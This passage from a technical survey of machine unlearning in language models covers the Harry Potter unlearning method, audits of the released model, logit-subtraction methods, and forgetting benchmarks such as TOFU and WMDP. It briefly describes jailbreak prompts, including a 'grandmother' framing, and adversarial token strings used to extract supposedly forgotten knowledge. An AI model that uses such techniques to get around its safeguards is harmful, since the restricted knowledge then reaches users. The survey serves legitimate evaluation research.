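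Eldan and Russinovich found two weaknesses in this formula. First, the reinforced model may have learned the plot well enough to predict a different friend next. If it raises the logit for "Hermione" and lowers the one for "Ron", the formula penalises only "Hermione", and "Ron" ends up more likely than before. Second, when the prompt already names a main character, the baseline model may give the right answer such a high probability that more training hardly changes the logits, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

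### The dictionary of anchor terms

Eldan and Russinovich's second technique was to replace names and expressions specific to the books with generic ones. They gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list these expressions, each with a substitute that would fit the same sentence. The combined dictionary covered about 1,500 expressions, which they called anchor terms. It replaced "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball", "Ron" with "Tom" and "Harry" with "Jon".

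They then replaced the anchor terms in each block of text, ran the baseline model on the result and recorded its predictions. The model's most likely continuations of "Harry Potter studies" include "magic", but with an ordinary name in place of Harry Potter, they might be "art" or "the sciences". The goal of training is to make the model predict these ordinary continuations even when the sentence still names Harry Potter.

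To break the link between Harry Potter and magic, Eldan and Russinovich trained the model on contexts that keep the original names but lead to generic continuations. They rejected the simpler idea of giving the word "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon", because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the output back.

The disguise creates a problem when a name occurs twice. In the sentence *Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is Harry"*, the disguised text leads the model to predict "Jon" at the end. Training on that label would teach the model that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon, and Eldan and Russinovich found that their models did start to contradict themselves in this way. To correct this, they left each anchor term out of the loss after its first appearance in a 512-token block, and lowered the logits of the substitutes for terms that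 had already appeared. The software also has to track positions, because an anchor term and its substitute may differ in length.

### One sentence worked through

The final labels combine both techniques. The formula uses the baseline model's logits for the disguised text instead of the original. The reinforced model's logits still come from the original text.

This example uses the sentence "Harry was so excited that he set off to find" and a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens. The logits in this table are invented.

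| Token | Baseline, original text | Reinforced, original text | Formula alone | Baseline, disguised text | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | −32.0 |
| Hermione | 8.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −40.0 |
| them | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| a | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The extra training has raised the logit of "Hermione" by 1.2 and lowered that of "Ron" by 0.2. The formula alone subtracts 5 × 1.2 = 6 from the logit of "Hermione" and nothing from that of "Ron", so the probability of "Ron" rises from about 0.58 to about 0.94. The label would then be "Ron", a name that the model should forget.

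With the disguise, the model's input is "Jon was so excited that he set off to find", which makes either friend's name an unlikely continuation. The reinforced model's logit for "Ron" is now 6.8 higher than the baseline's, so "Ron" drops to 2.0 − 5 × 6.8 = −32. "Hermione" drops to −40, and "them" stays at 6.5. The label is the token with the highest logit, here "them".

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning of the baseline model, with the original text as input and the generic tokens as labels. Eldan and Russinovich report that this takes roughly 150 gradient steps. In a passage they published, one "Harry" that comes after the names "Hermione" and "Ron" has the label "Jack". In the phrase "directed their wands", the label for "wands" is "gaze".

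This design avoids the main weakness of gradient ascent. The model always has a specific token to learn, and the loss can't fall below zero, so training has a natural end. The method has no retain set, but for ordinary words the label is usually what the model would have predicted anyway. This probably helps preserve the model's other abilities, partly replacing a retain term.

### Results on Llama 2

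Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a familiarity score. GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on passages from the books, such as the start of a scene in a classroom, and then graded the model's continuations. A continuation that revealed a name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only brought in wizards or fantasy. GPT-4 graded unreliably, so Eldan and Russinovich inspected the final model's answers by hand. They calculated a second score on 30 prompts by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to next tokens specific to the books.

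| Gradient steps | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from continuations | 0.290 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| "the" after "Harry Potter studies" | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.574 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
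| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

The familiarity scores fell by about 98 per cent, and none of the seven general benchmarks lost more than 2.6 percentage points. "Magic" took longer to disappear than most book-specific tokens, and its probability went mainly to "the". Some associations survived. For the sentence about a boy in a Defense against the Dark Arts class who "felt the scar on his", the baseline model gave "forehead" virtually all of the probability. After 120 steps, "hand" was the most likely completion at 0.62, but "forehead" still had a probability of 0.19.

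The new answers were fluent, unlike the output of gradient ascent. The model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". In another completion, Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball.

The abstract gives a figure of about one GPU-hour for fine-tuning, compared with more than 184,000 for pre-training. The introduction gives 30 minutes on four GPUs, or two GPU-hours, and it's unclear whether either figure includes training the reinforced model. In any case, the method uses far less compute than retraining would.

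Neither technique did as well alone. Subtracting the reinforced logits without the dictionary lowered familiarity only modestly at any setting, and had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about best friends. The dictionary alone could match the combined method's familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more. WinoGrande, for example, fell to 0.61.

The dictionary also limits where the method can be used. Eldan and Russinovich pointed out that the novels are full of invented words, which makes expressions specific to them easy to find. They noted that a textbook, by contrast, conveys ideas that no list of names would capture. They had also relied to some extent on GPT-4's knowledge of the books, although preliminary experiments suggested that a model without this knowledge could still identify the terms. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024), which recasts the method as a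 causal intervention, reports that forgetting worked almost as well when the documents about a person were not factual, so a developer might not need accurate information about someone to make a model forget them.

### Invented answers

When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model replied that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". Yao and colleagues cited this as a fault of the method and argued that no answer is better than an incorrect one.

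Eldan and Russinovich could reply that a model should behave as if it had never read the novels, and that a language model often guesses when given an unfamiliar name. This would justify most of the completions. For example, a reader who asks for a story about Harry and his friends gets a different story, which is harmless and more useful than no story. But it would not fully justify the answer about the actor, because a model retrained without the novels would still have read encyclopedia articles and film reviews, and could say that Harry Potter is a fictional wizard. Eldan and Russinovich conceded that their method might also make a model forget such material, and suggested fine-tuning on it again afterwards.

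The objection is much stronger when the subject is a real person. Someone who asks a company to delete their data is unlikely to be satisfied with a model that invents a career for them. The method chooses labels for their plausibility, without checking whether the resulting statement is true.

### Later tests of the released model

Eldan and Russinovich reported a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" from a series called "Harry Hex", and it could still supply the insult "Mudblood". They considered such leaks to be knowledge anyone could get from Wikipedia. Since their prompts might have missed other traces, they released the model and invited others to look for them.

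Lynch, Guo and colleagues carried out the most systematic search in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). Using GPT-4 as the grader, they found that the released model's familiarity was 77 per cent lower than the original model's. This drop is large, though smaller than the one Eldan and Russinovich reported, perhaps because the grading was different. They then ran eight tests.

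Two of these were favourable. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model remained less familiar with the books than Llama 2, although Llama 2 did so badly in both languages that the comparison means little. They also told Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. This lowered its familiarity, but not to the level of the unlearned model, so the fine-tuning had achieved more than the instruction did.

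Three tests tried to bring the knowledge back:

- Jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's restrictions, raised familiarity modestly. In one of them, the user explained that a grandmother used to read the books aloud and that the details were fading.
- Putting the first lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, into the prompt also raised familiarity. The summaries were meant to leave out the answers to the test prompts.
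- In a relearning test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model came close to the familiarity that Llama 2 had started with. It still trailed a Llama 2 that had received the same extra training.

The most damaging results came from changing the kind of question. The familiarity score rises when a model writes words specific to Harry Potter, and the training labels had removed exactly those words. Lynch and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions about the series. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. When it chose between two answers by writing "A" or "B", most of the gap between the models disappeared. The training had not discouraged the model from writing the correct letter, because letters are not anchor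 terms.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick the correct answer to each two-choice question. The probes were as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original on easy questions and only a little less accurate on hard ones, so the information was still inside the model.

The eighth test, for unintended damage, showed that the model had become less familiar with four of five related areas, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The model had therefore lost some knowledge it should have kept, and it still had much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

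Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by other means in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. The model correctly answered direct questions in Russian about who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are. They wrote that Lynch and colleagues had observed the same thing, but Lynch and colleagues had found lower familiarity in Russian. Both results can be right, because Schwarzschild and colleagues asked a few direct questions, while Lynch and colleagues had the model continue scenes. In a separate test, unlearning made correct answers to Harry Potter questions less likely, but they generally remained more likely than false ones.

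Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran an automated search for short strings of tokens that would make the model produce a given text. They elicited 57 per cent of a set of Harry Potter texts from Llama 2 and 50 per cent from the unlearned model. One string, a jumble that included the words "brave theme", produced Dumbledore's well-known line about choices and abilities.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found leaks without an automated search. He ran the model on a home computer with default settings and typed in ten prompts, without having read all of the original paper. Two of the replies named Harry Potter. One explained that a "muggle" is a person without magical powers in "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett", and the other credited the series to Michael Scott. Another reply identified "he who shall not be named" as Voldemar Grunther, supposedly a video game character.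 Shostack later asked why a British man called Harry Potter might find life ridiculous, and the model correctly named J. K. Rowling's series. A dozen prompts is a tiny sample, but it was enough to refute the statement in the original paper's abstract that the method had effectively erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter-related content.

How serious these failures are depends on the goal. Eldan and Russinovich set out to match a model retrained without the novels. Such a model would produce many of the same leaks, because muggles and Dumbledore's sayings appear all over the internet, so an unlearned model that can't say who Harry Potter is has forgotten too much. Their abstract sets a stricter standard, which a model fails if it can define a muggle. The probes and the trivia questions show that the unlearned model fell well short of this stricter standard. They can't show how far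 it was from a retrained model, because none of these tests included one.

### Learning the target first and subtracting it

The reinforced model is one example of a wider strategy. Several methods train a model to know the forget set *better* and then subtract the result from the weights or the output, because making a model learn something better is stable and well understood, while making it forget directly is not.

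The version that works on weights is older than the Harry Potter experiment. Huang and colleagues trace it to Ilharco and colleagues, who in 2022 described the task vector, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task. For unlearning, as Pang and colleagues describe it, the developer fine-tunes the model on the forget set and then subtracts the task vector from the original weights. This is the same arithmetic as Huang and colleagues' extrapolation with α set to 1, so the step back from the original weights is the same length as the fine-tuning step forward. Subtracting the vector should produce forgetting if the model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights, because a step back would then have the opposite effect of a step forward. Huang and colleagues rely on this assumption, which becomes less safe as the step gets longer.

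Their own method differs in allowing a longer step back and in using a KL term to keep unrelated material out of the difference between the two models. They compared the methods on the MUSE benchmark, with BBC news articles as the forget set. The table gives scores for reproducing the articles, answering questions about them, and answering questions about articles the model should remember.

| Model | Text of forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
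|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |

Reversing the task vector caused almost no forgetting. Extrapolation with α = 1 uses the same formula but comes fairly close to the retrained model, so the improvement presumably comes from how Huang and colleagues trained the memorising model. With α = 4, the model forgets far more than it would through retraining. A model that has never seen the articles still scores 33.1 on questions about them, so the score of 1.6 at α = 4 suggests that the larger step suppressed answers the model could have worked out from other knowledge. That may suit a developer who wants the topic gone, but it takes the model further from the usual ideal for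 a deletion request.

The Harry Potter method's poor score on retained articles may not reflect the full method. Pang and colleagues and *Replay What Matters* (2026) both describe it as subtracting a scaled difference between the reinforced and original models from the output distribution. A baseline that did only this would lack the dictionary of anchor terms, and Eldan and Russinovich had found that subtraction alone worked badly. News articles also contain few invented words for such a dictionary to replace.

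Subtraction can also take place while the model is writing. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) leave the original model untouched and train a small assistant model to know the forget set and nothing else. Their method, called ULD (unlearning from logit difference), subtracts the assistant's logits at every token:

$$l_{forget}(Y\mid X) = l(Y\mid X;\theta) - \alpha\, l_a(Y\mid X;\phi)$$

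Here *l* and *l_a* are the logits of the original model and the assistant for the next token *Y* after the text *X*, and θ and φ are their weights. Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, α is 1, and the prompt is "Isaac Newton was a famous". Suppose also that the original model gives "physicist" a logit of 7 and "poet" 4, while the assistant gives them 5 and 0. The difference is 2 for "physicist" and 4 for "poet", so the combined system calls Newton a poet. For the same sentence about Aristotle, the assistant should give every token the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the combined system gives the same answer as the original model.

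The assistant is therefore trained to minimise ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set and to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary on the retain set. Neither loss can decrease without limit. This design also makes gaps in the retain set less of a problem. No retain set can cover everything a model has learned, and a conventional method may damage whatever is left out, whereas the assistant only has to avoid learning it. Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and trained fewer than 20 million added weights, which made training more than three times as fast as with the most efficient comparable method.

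On the hardest setting of TOFU, where the model must forget a tenth of the invented authors, ULD scored 0.48 for forgetting, where the retrained model scores 1, and its utility stayed at the original 0.62. The best competing method in that test, which used the bounded loss of Zhang and colleagues, scored 0.29 for forgetting and 0.53 for utility. Much of ULD's result came from training on paraphrased and deliberately falsified copies of the forget set. Without them, its forgetting score fell to 0.0000001 and its utility to 0.53. Giving the competing methods the same extra data made them worse.

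Ji and colleagues also tested ULD on Harry Potter, using a Mistral 7B model that they had first fine-tuned on excerpts from the books. ULD reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text from a BLEU score of 8.02 to 0.67, slightly below the model's score of 0.74 before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks barely changed, from 66.93 to 66.85 per cent. Gradient ascent with a KL term reduced the overlap to zero, but accuracy fell to 55.41 per cent.

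ULD can also produce invented answers. Subtraction makes the true answer less likely and favours the next most likely one, which nobody has chosen here. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the system's reply contained the claim that Newton "was never born", followed by a description of him as an English mathematician and physicist. After more training, its reply was that Newton had never existed and was a fictional character.

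The assistant also has to run alongside the original model whenever the system generates text, which can slow it down. More importantly, the original weights still hold everything they held before. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ensure the subtraction always happens, but anyone who obtains the weights can leave out the assistant and get the original answers.

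## How forgetting is measured

Researchers improvised the tests of the Harry Potter model, but most now use shared benchmarks. These usually have two sets of questions: forget questions, which the model should fail, and retain questions, which it should answer as well as before. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found this design in 82 per cent of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31 per cent of the papers.

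A low score on the forget questions shows that the model no longer gives the right answer, but not what it does instead. Loss on the forget set has the same limitation.

### TOFU's invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* to have full control over what a model had learned. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. In a trial run, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often included the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", so for the final version the team fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

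They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make either model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the models learned the facts during fine-tuning, producing a retrained model takes only another short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors.

The main measurement is the truth ratio. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer in the same form might be romance. For each question *q*, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase *ã* of the right answer and five wrong answers *â*₁ to *â*₅. The truth ratio compares their probabilities:

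$$R_{truth}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents convert the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact training wording. If the per-token probability is 0.5 for the paraphrase and averages 0.1 for the wrong answers, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the model has learned the answer. A ratio of 1 means the paraphrase and the wrong answers are equally probable on average, and a ratio above 1 means the wrong answers are more probable.

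The goal is not to make this ratio as high as possible. A retrained model guesses, and some of its guesses favour the truth. Forget quality therefore measures how closely the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set match the retrained model's, using a statistical test called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of questions in each model with a ratio at or below that value. The largest difference between the two shares is *D*. Solving the formula that Maini and colleagues give for the p-value yields

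$$p = 2\exp\!\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right)$$

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of questions put to the two models and any result above 1 counts as 1. The p-value is roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It serves directly as the forget quality, so higher is better, and values below 0.05 conventionally mean that the two models are distinguishable.

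### Forget quality worked through

Suppose the forget set contains 40 questions about two authors. The table gives invented counts of questions by truth ratio, and we assume the largest gap falls at one of the two boundaries, 0.5 or 1.

| Model | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 | Largest gap *D* | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10 | 20 | 10 | – | – |
| Before unlearning | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.00000009 |
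| Moderate unlearning | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Excessive unlearning | 2 | 8 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.00009 |

Before unlearning, 90 per cent of the ratios lie below 0.5, compared with 25 per cent for the retrained model. The excessively unlearned model errs in the other direction. It gives wrong answers a higher probability than right ones on 30 questions, while a model never trained on the authors would do so on only 10. Comparing the two would reveal that the unlearned model had been trained to avoid correct answers.

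The score also depends on the number of questions. A gap of 0.15 gives a forget quality of 0.81 with 40 questions but about 0.0002 with 400, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

Forget quality can fail to penalise excessive forgetting when a model has collapsed completely. Maini and colleagues warn that a model writing gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, which can make its truth ratios look like the retrained model's. They therefore report forget quality together with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores. The scores come from three measures, each computed on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the right answer and the model's own answer (measured by ROUGE), and a rescaled truth ratio. A single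 low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods: gradient ascent, two versions of it with a retain term, and training on replies such as "I don't know". None did well on both measures. No method reached a forget quality of 0.05 when there were two authors to forget. Some methods did with more authors, but the models became unusable, and one model answered a question about a writer's future plans with "running running running".

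### MUSE, WMDP and RWKU

The other main benchmarks use real material.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main forget test | Retrained model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Up to 20 of 200 invented authors | Truth ratio on 20 questions per author | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or Harry Potter books | Reproducing text, answering questions, detecting training data | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No |
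| RWKU | 200 famous people | 13,131 questions and other prompts | No |

*MUSE* (2024) evaluates unlearning on six properties. An unlearned model should not reproduce the forgotten text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was once in the training data. The model should stay useful on other material. The method should also work on larger forget sets and for several unlearning requests in a row.

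A membership inference attack tests whether a model reveals its training data by guessing from the model's confidence whether it was trained on a given text. Unusually high confidence suggests the model was trained on the text. Unusually low confidence does too, because a model would predict an ordinary news article better than that if it had never seen it. The test therefore penalises excessive forgetting, as forget quality does.

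The benchmark's designers told GPT-4 to avoid questions answerable from common knowledge alone. A retrained model can still answer some of them, as one did in the BBC news experiment by Huang and colleagues, so a model that scores zero has forgotten too much.

*The WMDP Benchmark* is a proxy test for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Specialists considered how a model might help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of what the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. According to the paper, a low score means that the model probably lacks the dangerous knowledge, but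 later audits mostly dispute this inference.

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), which Jin and colleagues released in 2024, gives the developer only a famous person's name, so the developer has to find or write the forget set. The tests include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Other questions check whether the model still knows neighbouring facts. None of the methods originally tested did well at both forgetting the person and retaining the neighbouring facts. Thaker and colleagues object that the benchmark assumes knowledge of a person can be cleanly separated from the surrounding facts.

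### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

WMDP's multiple-choice format doesn't test what a model writes, because the software only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and takes the highest. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. Besides measuring the usual accuracy, it had the models write answers and used another model to judge whether the correct answer followed from each one. The share of written answers that passed is called the entailment score.

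Two of the methods had almost the same accuracy, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. NPO, the bounded loss of Zhang and colleagues, scored 28 per cent. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and was published with WMDP, scored 27 per cent. On a question about the risk of obtaining virus particles, both models chose D when the answer was B. When generating text, however, the NPO model repeated "@nate", while the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

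The RMU and NPO models reached similar accuracy in different ways. RMU changed the order of the logits for the four answer letters but kept roughly their original range. NPO pushed all four close to zero, and the model's most likely tokens were meaningless. NPO also did much worse than RMU on other tasks that required writing, which were mathematics problems and following instructions. On multiple-choice tests of general ability, the two families of methods did about equally well.

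Multiple-choice tests can also make unlearning look *less* effective than it is. Methods that train a model to refuse scored badly on WMDP, presumably because a model that would decline to answer in conversation still gives the correct letter the highest probability. Results for these methods varied much more when the models wrote out their answers. One method, which trained the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer, also kept mathematics and instruction-following scores close to the original model's.

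Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of how much supposedly forgotten knowledge a model still reveals. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU models with equal accuracy could have very different entailment scores, so some models that fail to pick the right letter still write more correct answers than others. To make the answers easy to grade, they showed the models two examples in the form "C. tiger", which steered the models back towards the four options. Their test therefore only partly measures what a model would reveal to a user who asks an open question without such examples.

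### Reworded and multi-step questions

Tests that compare wording can also miss leaks in free text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) examined a small Llama model after it had unlearned 20 of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Some of the benchmark's scores fell almost to zero, which should mean strong forgetting, but the model still gave the sensitive facts in different words. The paper calls this "spurious unlearning". Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, cite an earlier finding that rewording the question could raise an unlearned model's score tenfold.

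Evaluators can also ask about a fact indirectly. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such questions from the model's own knowledge. Before unlearning, they asked the model about a person such as Stephen King, then about the books and characters it mentioned, and stored the replies as a network of linked facts. They turned paths through the network into questions. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" follows one link, and "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" follows two.

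The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 12 methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B, using the people in RWKU. The last column covers facts one step away from each person, which the model should have kept.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 69.6 |
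| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

The original model's accuracy falls as questions require more steps, but the unlearned models' accuracy rises. On average, they keep about a fifth of the original's accuracy on one-step questions and two-fifths on three-step questions. Using another name for the intermediate person or thing in a two-step question raised the average by a further 2.4 points.

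Shah and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They decoded the model's activations layer by layer and found that the answer to a one-step question mostly appeared in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book appeared in the first 11 layers and the author later. Unlearning on direct questions might therefore disrupt the one-step route and leave the two-step route usable. The analysis compared questions on the original model, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

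The study's ranking of methods by forgetting agreed closely with RWKU's (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). RWKU therefore seems reasonably good at identifying the better of two methods, but a low score on it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The study's approach depends on getting the model to state what it knows, which Shah and colleagues found difficult for specialist subjects such as those in WMDP.

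*Do LLMs Really Forget?* builds networks of related facts and uses other language models to judge whether a supposedly forgotten fact can be inferred from those the model retains. This is a stricter standard than matching a model retrained without the forgotten data, since the retrained model could still infer some of the forgotten facts.

### Passing the test without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues tested the effects of small changes to a benchmark. They allowed only questions an ordinary user might ask in English, which excluded jailbreaks, strange strings of characters and translation.

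One variation on the TOFU benchmark puts two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author born in Astana and one about a retained author born in Accra. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, failed to flag the prompt, so the model named both authors. ECO and the "I don't know" model had both done well on retained questions asked alone. Gradient ascent, usually the weakest method, was hardly affected by the pairing, although its answers were worse to begin with.

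One test for WMDP used ordinary exam questions that the model should still answer, with one wrong option replaced by "SARS-CoV-2". This should make a question easier, if anything, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing. The model seems to have learned to fail whenever certain words appear, even when they don't matter to the question.

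Averages can hide a similar problem in the unmodified benchmark. WMDP uses MMLU to check retained knowledge. RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, but the score on its virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent.

Some methods can score well on a benchmark without changing the model. Almost every question and answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names to be forgotten and replaces the answer with an apology. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked 99.7 per cent of the forget questions and no retained ones, missing one pair that gave only a surname. The filter would not pass TOFU's own test, because a retrained model doesn't apologise and the truth ratio is undefined when every answer containing the name has a probability of zero. But many papers report only accuracy, on which the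 filter is almost perfect.

On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned a different shortcut, relying on the word "college". The testing software begins each question with its topic, and the topics of the harmless questions typically included that word. Without the opening phrase, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Thaker and colleagues accept that all tests of language models are sensitive to wording, but argue that a reworded question that brings back someone's personal details is a breach of privacy and so more serious than an unstable score on a mathematics test. They recommend that benchmarks keep some questions secret, in formats that developers haven't seen, and that papers state what kind of user or attacker a method should withstand. They would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and use "censorship"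 or "alignment" for suppressing a general topic.

### Testing the metrics

To test the metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small Llama models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in varied formats, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. The first column of the table gives the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair of models, one from each group, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

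The team then took about 400 unlearned models and kept those that were still useful and had forgotten according to a given metric. They applied two stress tests to these models. The first was quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and should not bring back any knowledge. The second was relearning, with a retrained model for comparison. A metric scores 1 if its results hold up under these tests. The table shows 6 of the 12 metrics.

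| Metric | Separates the two groups | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (a variant) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

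Extraction strength ranked first. It measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest. If the model needs the first 4 of 20 tokens, the score is 0.8. Exact memorisation is what Jang and colleagues called memorisation accuracy. ROUGE, one of the most common metrics, was among the worst at separating the two groups, partly because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

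Membership inference separated the groups well but was unreliable after quantisation. Fan and colleagues found that quantisation also greatly changed a model's score on a different metric. After NPO, the model scored 2.1 on questions about MUSE's forgotten books, which suggested almost complete forgetting, but it scored 30.3 once they had reduced its weights to four bits.

These rankings come from one benchmark and a one-billion-parameter model, so they may not hold for larger models or for knowledge learned in pre-training. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another metric, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the model's confidence in an answer's most important tokens.

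Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. In the next table, the forgetting score combines their four best knowledge metrics, and the privacy score measures how closely membership inference results match the retrained model's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, and higher is better in every column. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use a reference model.

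| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

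Gradient ascent forgets the most but ranks last, because its behaviour on the forget set is very different from the retrained model's. Training on "I don't know" forgets too little and also loses points on privacy. The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess some answers, so a higher forgetting score is not always an improvement. Dorna and colleagues add that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

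Calculating the privacy score requires a retrained model, which the developer of a commercial LLM usually doesn't have. Dorna and colleagues therefore tuned every method using only the forgetting and utility scores. A developer choosing by those two scores would pick NPO over SimNPO, although SimNPO comes much closer to the retrained model.

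## Losses derived from preference learning

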